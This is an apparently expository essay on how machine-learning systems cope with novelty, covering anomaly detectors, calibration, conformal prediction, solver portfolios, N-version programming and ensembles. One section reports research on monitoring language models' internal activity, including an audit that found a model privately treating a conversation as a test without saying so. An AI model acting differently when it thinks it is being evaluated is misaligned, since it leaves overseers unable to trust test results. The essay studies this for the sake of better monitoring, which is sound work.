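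The main cause is probably that a classifier discards information it doesn't need for its task. Naming one of 54 groups takes only six yes-or-no answers, and training gives the network no reason to keep anything else from the image. Garrepalli and colleagues tried to make a network keep more by also training it to reconstruct the image, but this improved detection using the highest logit only from 0.717 to 0.724.

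The use of reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar inputs has a longer history. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau's self-driving van, NavLab, used a network that predicted the steering angle and also tried to reproduce the camera image. If the reproduction was poor, the steering angle was not to be trusted. The idea is hard to carry over to modern networks, and Dietterich said of this approach in 2024 that "very few people can get this to work". Networks with too much capacity learn to compress and restore images of any kind, so the error stays low even for things absent from their training data.

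### Good classifiers as detectors

Dietterich also described experiments by Vaze, Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who asked whether specialised detectors were needed. They trained ordinary classifiers carefully, using up-to-date techniques such as varying the training pictures and changing the learning rate on a schedule, and took the highest logit as the anomaly score. This method performed as well as the best specialised detectors. They also built harder tests from bird species, aircraft models and ImageNet, grading the novel categories by how close in meaning they were to the familiar ones.

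Dietterich argues that a network detects that an elephant is novel by the absence of familiar features. The elephant's head activates few of the features that the network learned from other animals, so every logit is low. The network doesn't detect the novelty from the trunk and tusks, because it has no features for them.

Dietterich supported this by blurring the objects in photographs and watching which features changed. Nearly all the variation in the score came from features that respond to something on a familiar object. This also predicts the method's failures. An elephant with wings would score as an ordinary elephant because the classifier does not respond to the wings, and a familiar animal half hidden behind a tree may be flagged as novel. Dietterich reported AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.91 for the highest logit. At 0.73, a random familiar picture scores as more novel than a random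 novel one 27 percent of the time.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that a network's classification accuracy did not reliably predict how well it supported the detection of unfamiliar images. The study compared 56 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, but different training methods, on eight sets of such images. So the advice to train a good classifier holds for the kind of training that Vaze and colleagues used, but an engineer who picks the most accurate network available may get a poor detector.

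### No detector works for every kind of novelty

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that no detector can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which novelties matter.

No detector can be guaranteed to catch every possible kind of novelty. Any useful detector must accept some inputs, and a source of novelty could produce only inputs that it accepts. The detector would then miss all of them, however well it did on the novelties its designers tried.

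Detectors can still work well in practice despite the theorem, because leaves and worms are not chosen to evade them. The theorem means that each detector relies on an assumption about what novelty looks like. Isolation forests work if novel items lie in sparse regions, and scoring by the highest logit works if novel items lack familiar parts. These assumptions are least reliable against an attacker, who can search for inputs the detector fails to flag.

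Zhang and colleagues also examined why generative models, which learn how probable each picture is and so seem natural detectors, have given unfamiliar pictures higher probabilities than the ones they were trained on. One explanation is that a probable item needn't be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect the coin. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the models have estimated the probabilities badly. If this is right, better generative models should help, although the theorem would still apply to any model.

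### What foundation models changed

If features limit detection, a network trained on far more than the task requires should do better. Dietterich expected this of foundation models in 2024, and there is now good evidence for it. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) attached two simple label-free detectors to the features of large vision and language models, without training those models further. One measures how far an input lies from the average of the familiar data, relative to how much those data normally vary in that direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The other trains a small network to judge whether an input is typical of its immediate surroundings.

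Across 59 combinations of model and task, both detectors improved as the models improved. Which detector was better varied among small or older models, but the two performed almost equally with the largest models. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, the detector based on local surroundings reached an AUROC of 0.943 using the vision model DINOv3, close to the results of networks trained specially for the purpose.

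This result is not directly comparable with the 0.72 that Garrepalli and colleagues got, because their novel images came from the same collection as the familiar ones, while the novel images here come from another dataset. Garrepalli and colleagues warn that different collection methods may make this kind of test easier. Even so, a distance-based detector that was useless on a narrow classifier's features works well on broad features, which supports the view that the features were the main problem.

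Such tests also involve only a limited kind of novelty. CIFAR-10's cats, ships and lorries are new to the task, but the training data of a model trained on an enormous collection of pictures almost certainly included them. In the terms of Dietterich's 2024 talk, they lie inside the modelled universe.

Results are much worse on subjects that the broad training missed. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduced 3.1 million industrial images and tested three detectors built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Two needed no further training and one used 16 example images. The detectors had to pick out foreign items among almonds, a task chosen because it was comparatively simple. The paper concluded that models like CLIP can't be a universal solution, because they fail on specialised data outside their training. Microscope photographs of caddisflies are probably more like the almond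 images than like photographs of cats and lorries.

*Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) still finds that the similarities computed by models linking pictures and text are often not enough on their own for reliable detection. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes two further approaches. One uses a language model to invent categories that resemble the familiar ones but aren't on the list, which then stand in for novelty during training. For the insect classifier, these might be beetles, snails and leaf fragments. This should help with known categories that were left out, but not with things nobody has described.

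The other approach, for text, compares the probability a language model gives a passage before and after further training on the task. That training raises the probability of text like the task's but not of unrelated text. Taking the ratio of the two probabilities cancels out whatever makes a passage probable in general, such as short common words, which would otherwise hide this difference.

### Reading a language model's internal activity

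The detectors that Barkley and colleagues built can also screen prompts. The local detector checks the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, after the model has processed a prompt and before it begins to answer. This adds 5.4 milliseconds, and training the detector takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. A company could use it to pass unusual requests to a person or another system.

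Besides unfamiliar prompts, developers want to detect when a language model is pursuing something other than what its users asked for. They have mostly relied on reading its output and written reasoning, but that may be getting harder. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that more of the models' problem-solving now happens without appearing in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

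That activity consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate it into words with two copies of the language model. One copy turns a list of numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about the original activity. Pomerleau's van worked on the same principle, but it used the size of the reconstruction error, whereas here people use the description.

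Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a conversation as a test, though its answer did not mention this. These cases are relevant to the old condition that P_train must equal P_test. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use, even if the test questions are realistic.

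But the descriptions can mislead, because training rewards accurate recovery of the numbers and doesn't directly reward true or easily interpreted descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, and agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

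## Can a system know the limits of its own competence?

An anomaly detector's score doesn't show how likely the system is to classify an input correctly. Suppose two of the 54 insect groups look identical unless the gills are visible. A photograph of one of these insects from above is ordinary, since the training data include many like it, but the classifier can only guess between the two groups and is wrong half the time. If a technician photographs a stonefly on blue paper instead of the usual background, the detector flags the image, yet the classifier may still name the right group from the legs and tail.

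A detector can learn from inputs alone, but a competence model, which estimates the system's chance of success, also needs a record of whether the system got those inputs right. Engineers usually have such a record for familiar cases, so they can discover, for example, that the system is wrong on half of the photographs taken from above. They have little or no record for unfamiliar cases, which is the main weakness of the methods in this section.

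### From a hint to a main interest

Dietterich's published address twice comes close to the idea of a system that knows the limits of its own competence. In the experiment on the letters A and B, the isolation forest beat conformal prediction, a method for attaching a guaranteed level of confidence to predictions. Dietterich also remarked that satisfiability programs can tell when they have found a solution, a form of "metaknowledge" that ensembles of learned models lack.

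The slides for his 2017 talk go further. Dietterich listed several checks that a system can run on itself:

- **Class frequencies.** If a classifier gave 10 percent of held-back insects the label of one genus and now gives that label to 30 percent, either the stream has changed or the classifier is failing. The check can't tell which.
- **Timing.** Each speech sound tends to recur at a typical interval. If a speech recognizer's output departs from these intervals, noise may be spoiling part of the signal, and the recognizer can ignore the affected frequencies.
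- **Rising values.** In reinforcement learning, the estimated value should rise as the agent nears its goal. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 5 percent, a goal worth 1 has a value of 0.36 from 20 steps away and 0.60 from 10 steps away. If the estimate falls on the way, there may be a new obstacle.
- **Redrawing the input.** Pomerleau's driving network, ALVINN, predicted the steering angle and also reproduced the camera image.

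These checks are easy to run, but each can miss a failure that doesn't disturb the regularity it looks for. For example, a robot that can't sense glass will have smoothly rising value estimates until it hits a glass door.

ALVINN's check is the closest to a competence model, because the network computes the drawing and the steering angle from the same internal layer. If that layer has lost the information needed to draw the road, it has probably lost what it needs to steer. Pomerleau reported in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* that the quality of the drawing was a good estimate of reliability for networks trained to drive, though the method applied only to a restricted class of networks. However, the drawing's quality measures how unusual the scene is more directly than how well the network will steer. An unusual hedge could spoil the drawing even when the edges of the road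 are clear, and a network could draw a fork in the road well without having learned which way to go.

In Neumann's interview *AI Profiles* (2019), Dietterich named models of a predictor's own competence as his most interesting current project. He said that machine learning's predictions were accurate in aggregate, but that it was hard to tell how uncertain each one was.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, had just begun a programme on the same subject, Competency-Aware Machine Learning. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) illustrates the programme's purpose with a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects with 90 percent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other is 99 percent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

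If each of those times was a single judgement, the second car is the better choice despite its short record. A car with a true error rate of 10 percent would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of making at most one mistake in 99 tries. The passenger can't learn from either number whether the earlier rain was like tonight's.

### Calibration and the choice to abstain

The simplest competence model is the confidence a classifier already attaches to its answers. This confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct.

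Suppose the insect classifier labels ten specimens with confidences of 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 and 55 percent, and the fifth, eighth and tenth labels are wrong. Its average confidence is 82 percent and its accuracy is 70 percent, so on this small sample it is overconfident.

The classifier can also abstain on the specimens it is least confident about and leave them to a biologist. Coverage is the share of specimens it labels, and risk is the share of those labels that are wrong.

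| Rule | Specimens labelled | Coverage | Wrong labels | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| Confidence of at least 60% | 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| Confidence of at least 80% | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| Confidence of at least 90% | 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Confidence of at least 92% | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

Risk doesn't fall steadily as the classifier abstains more often. Moving from 80 to 90 percent removes two correct labels and keeps the confident mistake. The zero in the last row is weak evidence, since a classifier that was wrong half the time would still get all four labels right one time in 16.

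The best rule depends on how much a wrong label costs compared with a biologist's check. If it costs five times as much, labelling only four specimens is cheapest, with a total cost equal to 6 checks, compared with 15 for labelling everything. If it costs twice as much, labelling seven or nine is cheaper.

A classifier can be well calibrated without being good at abstaining, and vice versa. Halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but keep the specimens in the same order, so halving the threshold would produce the same choices. A classifier that reported 70 percent for every specimen would be perfectly calibrated on these ten but useless for deciding which ones to hand over.

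### Conformal prediction

Engineers can check calibration on held-back data, but a check on a limited sample is not a guarantee. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by ranking past errors.

Suppose a program forecasts the cost of clearing an invasive plant from a river, and a manager has 19 past forecasts to compare with the actual costs. The manager sorts the errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 18th is $7,000. If the next case comes from the same source as the first 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of taking one of the first 18. The manager can therefore report the next forecast as plus or minus $7,000, with at least 90 percent confidence.

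With n past cases and an accepted failure rate of δ, the margin is the error ranked (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up. A 99 percent guarantee needs at least 99 past cases, because with fewer that rank exceeds the number of cases.

The proof holds even if the program forecasts poorly, though the margin will then be wide. It assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling old and new cases would not change their probabilities. Conformal prediction therefore offered no guarantee in the experiment on letters, where the novel letters came from a different source.

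The guarantee is also weaker for an individual case than it seems. Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, warned that an 80 percent guarantee means only that the intervals contain the truth 80 percent of the time over all cases from the same distribution. If 90 percent of rivers are easy and the interval is always right for them, a 90 percent guarantee holds even if the interval is always wrong for the rest. He cited a theorem that a guarantee for each individual case is impossible. Without further assumptions, the result in the present case could be anything, because there may be no past cases exactly like it.

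### Predicting a whole run

A single forecast is not enough for a system that acts over many steps. Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, developed a method for this with funding from DARPA. They describe a person about to send a robot across a campus to collect breakfast, who would like to know how the trip will go before pressing the button. Their method gives an upper and a lower bound on the robot's score at every step, and the whole run stays between them with a chosen probability. It works as follows:

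1. Run the policy many times from randomly chosen starting states and record the score at each step.
2. Use some of the runs to learn rough bounds for each step. These depend on the starting state, so a difficult start gets wider bounds.
3. On other runs, measure how far the score strays outside the rough bounds, relative to how much it usually strays at that step. Keep only the largest value from each run.
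4. Rank these values as in the river forecast, and use the one at the required rank to widen the bounds at every step.

Keeping one value per run avoids the need for a separate interval at each step. To be 90 percent sure of all 50 steps using separate intervals, an engineer would normally require 99.8 percent confidence at each, which makes the intervals wider than necessary when the steps are correlated. In a simulation with ten strongly correlated quantities and a target of 80 percent, separate intervals were 33 percent wider than joint ones.

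The theorem assumes that the policy never changes and that new runs start from the same distribution of states as the old ones. The world must also keep behaving the same way, or old and new runs would not be exchangeable.

Dietterich and Hostetler tried the method on two simulated problems. In one, a manager with a limited budget spends 50 steps fighting tamarisk, an invasive tree, in a river network with seven stretches. In the other, a Blue team fights a Red team in the video game StarCraft 2, and Red receives an unpredictable number of reinforcements partway through. For each problem they used four amounts of data and four targets, from 80 to 99 percent, which makes 16 settings.

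| Method | Tamarisk: settings that met the target | StarCraft: settings that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rough bounds alone | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| With the conformal correction | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| With the correction and an extra margin | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The test was slightly lenient because a setting passed if the upper end of a confidence interval around its measured coverage reached the target. With a 90 percent target, a setting could pass with measured coverage about one percentage point too low.

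The rough bounds came from a standard learning method and failed in every setting, which is a good reason not to trust a learned self-estimate that nobody has corrected. The StarCraft column shows why an extra margin can be necessary. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the sets of runs an engineer might have collected, but any one set may be unrepresentative. The extra margin allows for this but makes the bounds wider.

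Wide bounds can make a guarantee nearly useless. When the StarCraft scores were whole numbers, many runs tied in the ranking, and some intervals meant to hold 90 or 95 percent of the time held 98 percent of the time. Adding a little random noise to the scores broke the ties. On the tamarisk problem, the correction grew quickly as the target rose from 80 to 99 percent, and a safety-critical user would want the higher target.

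Dietterich and Hostetler then checked whether the failures clustered. With a 90 percent target, about 10 percent of runs from each starting state should leave the bounds. They found little sign of clustering in the tamarisk problem. In StarCraft, when Blue began with at least ten more units than Red, 13 of the 21 starting states had failure rates significantly above 10 percent. With 20 Blue units against 7 Red ones, the rate was 38 percent. A commander who always attacked with overwhelming numbers would therefore stay within the bounds much less than 90 percent of the time, although the guarantee held over all battles.

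One remedy is to divide the starting states into regions and compute a separate correction for each. Dietterich and Hostetler estimated that reasonably tight bounds need at least 500 runs, so ten regions would need about 5,000. Collecting that many runs is easy in a video game but slow on a real river. Someone also has to identify each region, which is possible only if the records describe whatever distinguishes it.

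### A warning during the run

Bounds computed at the start of a run can't account for what happens later. One tamarisk run began with six of the seven stretches invaded. Native trees kept dying, one stretch needed four treatments, and the score left its predicted bounds at the sixth step, later than a manager would have wanted a warning.

Guyer and Dietterich (2022), in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, proposed an "autonomy contract". The user sets a target range for the final score, and the system updates its estimate of the probability of reaching that range at every step. The system acts alone while the probability stays above an agreed level, such as 99 percent, and alerts the user when it drops below that level. A manager could then request more money, or a StarCraft player could send reinforcements.

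This reverses the usual conformal question, since the user supplies the range and the system has to find the probability. The standard correction can't be run backwards because it can turn the 80 and 90 percent intervals into the same range, leaving no way to tell which probability belongs to it. Guyer and Dietterich avoid this by correcting the probability instead of the score.

For example, suppose the system's model gives a 5 percent chance that the final score will be too low. In 120 of 999 earlier runs, the score fell in the lowest 5 percent of the model's predicted distribution. The model underestimates the chance of low scores, so the corrected chance is about 12 percent, and the chance of success is 88 percent instead of 95. In tests on the same two problems, the corrected probabilities were well calibrated.

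A contract set at 99 percent depends on accurate estimates of rare failures, which require many runs. If the user responds to an alert by increasing the budget or providing a fresh squad, conditions differ from those of the earlier runs, so the probability the system reports afterward no longer has the same guarantee.

According to DARPA's *CAML*, the agency's programme, which has ended, aimed to give learning systems knowledge of their abilities, the conditions in which they acquired them, their strategies, and the situations where those strategies apply. The prediction intervals cover one part of this, the likelihood of success, but don't explain why a run is likely to fail.

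### Language models and the reward for guessing

A language model can state its confidence in words or numbers, or decline to answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the larger models of the time were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. This worked well on familiar kinds of question and partly carried over to new tasks, though the models' predictions were not well calibrated there.

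A model with a usable estimate of its chance of being right may still not act on it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that common tests discourage abstention because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

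Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 4 right, while the other abstains. The first scores 64 and the second 60, although the first gave 36 false answers and the second gave none.

Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold in a test's instructions and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75. The guessing model, with 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, now scores 64 − 108 = −44, while the abstaining model still scores 60.

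The argument about incentives is convincing, since developers train and choose models partly by their test scores. But it doesn't show that changing the scoring would be enough, because a model that is 90 percent confident in a false answer may still give it even when wrong answers are penalized.

Judging the limits of competence is harder for agents that carry out long tasks than for systems that answer questions. The nearest equivalent of the StarCraft method would be to record the outcomes of many tasks and use them to correct an agent's predictions. But the tasks people give agents vary much more than simulated battles do, and people tend to assign harder ones as agents improve. Last year's record would then be a poor guide to this year's tasks, even if the agent's self-estimates were well calibrated when developers tested them.

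### When conditions change

A system's estimates of its own accuracy can survive a distribution shift that changes only the mix of conditions, as long as they are right for each condition. In the earlier example, the car's vision system is much worse at night. Suppose the car becomes a taxi that works half its hours in the dark, where its accuracy is 60 percent, compared with 98 percent by day. Its overall accuracy is then 79 percent. A competence model that always gives the testing average of 96 percent will be badly wrong, but one that gives separate estimates of 98 percent for day and 60 percent for night will also average 79 percent.

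If the test pictures included no fog, the competence model has no results for fog to learn from, and it may treat a foggy morning as ordinary daylight and report 98 percent. The conformal guarantee does not apply, because foggy and clear pictures are not exchangeable.

*Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) relaxes that assumption by adapting the method to sequences in which each observation depends on the one before, such as daily river levels. It still assumes that the sequence is stationary, meaning that the same rule links each day to the next throughout, and a new dam upstream would break that assumption.

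Engineers can combine the two checks by using the competence estimate only when an anomaly detector classifies the input as familiar. This would catch the fog if the detector's features captured it, but it would also reject the stonefly on blue paper. If the detector missed the fog, the passenger would still see a reassuring competence estimate of 98 percent.

Operators can also test the competence model once results come in. If bounds that should hold 90 percent of the time fail in 6 of the last 20 runs, something has probably changed, because six or more failures would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. This works for a river manager, who sees the final cost of every run, but operators of the insect classifier get no such feedback unless a biologist rechecks some of the specimens it classified with high confidence.

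## Do portfolios of diverse methods survive failures nobody foresaw?

Minsky saw that people have another method to try when the first one fails, and Dietterich's seventh idea is to give machines the same ability. The machine keeps a portfolio of different methods for one task, with a rule for choosing among them or running them together. Having a biologist recheck the insect classifier's work likewise adds a second way of doing the same task.

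A backup can work even if nobody knows why the first method failed, but only if the same cause doesn't also make the backup fail.

### Seven solvers and a way to choose

Dietterich's main example is SATzilla, which solves satisfiability problems. Building a school timetable is one such problem, with constraints such as "no teacher is in two rooms at the same time". Many programs, called solvers, can work on these problems, but none is best on all of them. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) compared seven solvers on problems from past competitions, giving each 1,200 seconds per problem. The table shows four of the solvers.

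| Solver | Random problems solved | Hand-made problems solved | Industrial problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85% | 80% | 42% |
| Kcnfs06 | 81% | 33% | 13% |
| Minisat 2.0 | 62% | 73% | 76% |
| Eureka | 40% | 59% | 84% |

SATzilla tries to get the best of all of them. On hand-made problems it works as follows:

1. It runs March_dl04, which searches systematically, for 5 seconds. It then runs SAPS, which makes small random changes to a trial solution, for 2 seconds. Together these "presolvers" finish about half the problems.
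2. If both fail, it computes 48 features of the problem, such as the number of constraints and how far two short trial runs get.
3. From these features, it predicts how long each solver would need.
4. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

SATzilla solved 92 percent of the hand-made problems, compared with 80 percent for March_dl04, the best single solver. The gain was larger on a mixture of all three kinds of problem, where SATzilla solved 20 percent more than any single solver and took 159 seconds on average, while March_dl04 took 389. SATzilla also won three gold medals at the field's 2007 competition.

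These percentages exclude the problems that none of the seven solvers could finish in time, about a third of the collection. A perfect chooser would therefore score 100 percent, and the 92 percent measures how close SATzilla came to that. It gives no evidence about problems that defeat every solver in the portfolio.

A larger portfolio is not always better. The address describes SATzilla choosing among seven solvers, but the version for hand-made problems used only five. SATzilla's predictions are imperfect, so each extra solver gives it another chance to choose badly, and removing a weak one can improve the results.

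### Why one success is enough

Dietterich noted that satisfiability solvers can detect when they have found a solution, because a solution is easy to check even if it was hard to find. A finished timetable, for example, can be checked one constraint at a time. A portfolio of solvers therefore needs only one member to succeed, and the failures of the others only use up time. If three solvers each fail on 10 percent of problems, and they fail independently, all three fail on only 0.1 percent.

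The check is less helpful when no solution exists. Nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm that a timetable is impossible, so the user has to trust the solver that reports it. SAPS can never report that a timetable is impossible, because its random search might have missed a solution.

More importantly, the check only compares the answer with the listed constraints. If the school forgot to write down that the chemistry teacher doesn't work on Fridays, all seven solvers may return a timetable with chemistry on Friday, and each timetable will pass. SATzilla can recover when a solver fails for an unknown reason, but switching solvers can't make up for a missing constraint.

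SATzilla is therefore an odd example of protection against unknown unknowns. The main uncertainty it handles is which solver will be fastest, and it does so by predicting a time for each. In Dietterich's terms, that is a known unknown. The simplest parts of the design fit his purpose better, because the presolvers run on every problem and the next-best solver takes over after a crash, whether or not anyone predicted the trouble.

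Later designs depend less on complicated predictions. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) replaced SATzilla's selection method with a nearest-neighbour method, which chooses a solver based on how the solvers did on the most similar past problems, and reported that it was both simpler and more efficient. A computer with several processors can avoid choosing by running all the solvers at once and stopping when one succeeds. On a single processor, seven solvers sharing 1,200 seconds would get only about 171 seconds each.

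Like SATzilla, a language model router chooses a method for each problem, but it usually can't check the answer. The router predicts which of several models will answer a request well enough, often to save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model. If it sends an unusual request to a model that can't handle it, the answer may still read fluently, and the router has no signal to try another model. Programming is closer to SATzilla's situation because tests can check the code, though the check is only as good as the tests.

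### The arithmetic of a vote

Without a way to check its members' answers, a portfolio has to combine them. An ensemble of learned models averages its members' predictions or takes a vote. In *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, Dietterich (2000) gave the condition for an ensemble to be more accurate than any of its members, which is that the members must be better than random guessing and diverse, meaning that they make different errors on new cases.

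Suppose three models are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two models are wrong (probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027) or if all three are (probability 0.001). The majority is therefore wrong 2.8 percent of the time, a little over a quarter of the error rate of one model.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as fog, that makes all three wrong together in 5 percent of cases. In the other 95 percent, the models err independently, each in 5.3 percent of those cases, which brings each model's total error rate to 10 percent. The majority is wrong in 5 percent of all cases because of the shared cause and in another 0.8 percent because two or more models happen to err together.

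| Source of the errors | One model wrong | Majority of three wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half from a shared cause | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All from a shared cause | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding models doesn't remove the errors they share. If 21 models erred independently, the majority would be wrong in about one case in a million, but with the shared cause it would still be wrong in 5 percent of cases. The last column shows that a perfect check doesn't help much either, since it can't pick out a right answer when no model has given one.

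Making "different errors" is also not quite enough. Suppose three models are each wrong in 40 percent of cases, with exactly two of them wrong in 60 percent of cases and none wrong in the rest. Each is better than a coin toss and no two make the same set of mistakes, but the majority vote is wrong 60 percent of the time. An ensemble needs errors that rarely coincide. If no two of the three models were ever wrong together, the vote would always be right, so an ensemble designed to separate its members' weaknesses can do better than one whose members err independently.

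### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

Software engineers had tested the assumption of independence three decades before the address. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the system takes a vote among the results. Some designs use only two programs and treat disagreement as a sign of error. On the Airbus A310, for example, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long.

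For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

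Six of the programs never failed, and all 27 were right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If failures had been independent, the expected number of such inputs would have been about 127, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, but allowed for only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson had carefully corrected the specification beforehand and did not think it caused these mistakes.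 Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults either, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both.

They cautioned that their result applied to one short program, and that it meant voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that voting was useless. No more than eight programs ever failed together, so a vote among all 27 would have been right on all one million inputs, though hardly anyone could have afforded 27 programs at the time. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

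### The same experiment with coding agents

Coding agents have since made extra versions easier to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

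Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, this circle is much larger than necessary, because the circle whose diameter is the longest side already contains the third point. Programs in all three languages and from several agents made this mistake. In 121 pairs of programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs combined programs from different agents.

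Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote for every possible trio.

| | Single programs | Trios that vote |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures at the 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence that voting is useful, and average failures did fall a lot. But one very bad program produced more than half of all the single-program failures, and voting removes nearly all of that damage because the other two members of a trio outvote it. This protection is useful when 200 tests can't identify the bad program in advance. Voting does almost nothing about the common mistake, as the 95th percentile shows, so the experiment gives much less support to voting as protection against a trap in the problem itself.

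### Deep ensembles when the data change

Neural networks in an ensemble usually have even more in common than the 27 students did. Engineers often train several copies of one network on the same data, each starting from different random numbers, and average their predictions. These "deep ensembles" do better than their individual members on data that differ from the training data. Many researchers have attributed this to diversity, expecting the members to disagree more as the data become less familiar.

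Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested that explanation in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). They compared ensembles of four networks with a large collection of single networks, on familiar photographs and on several kinds of shifted ones, including pictures from other sources and pictures with artificial blur or fog. A single network's accuracy on familiar pictures closely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones, and the same relationship held for the ensembles. For example, if single networks that score 95 percent on familiar pictures usually score 85 percent on shifted ones, an ensemble that scores 95 percent will also score about 85.

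In one comparison, four small networks combined matched a single larger one on the Brier score, which measures errors in predicted probabilities (zero is perfect). Both scored 0.084 on familiar pictures and 0.210 on shifted ones, and they improved on mostly the same pictures. Combining networks of different designs gave no extra robustness.

The ensemble's members disagreed more on unfamiliar pictures, but only because each was less certain about them. When average uncertainty was the same, they disagreed by nearly the same amount on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. This weakens the case for using an ensemble's disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs, since a single network's uncertainty provides much of the same information.

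Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance, because training one larger network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. But their results imply that an engineer who combines four networks gets roughly the benefit of one better network, and shouldn't expect any special protection when conditions change.

### Language models from different companies

Companies train their language models separately, with somewhat different methods and data, but the models often make the same mistakes, so a vote among them is less safe than it would be if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average,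 compared with a third of the time for random choices. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

This matters when three models vote and two of them are wrong. If those two choose different options, the result is a three-way tie, which at least reveals a problem. If they choose the same one, they outvote the model that is right. That would happen 33 percent of the time with random errors, but 60 percent of the time at the average rate that Kim and colleagues found.

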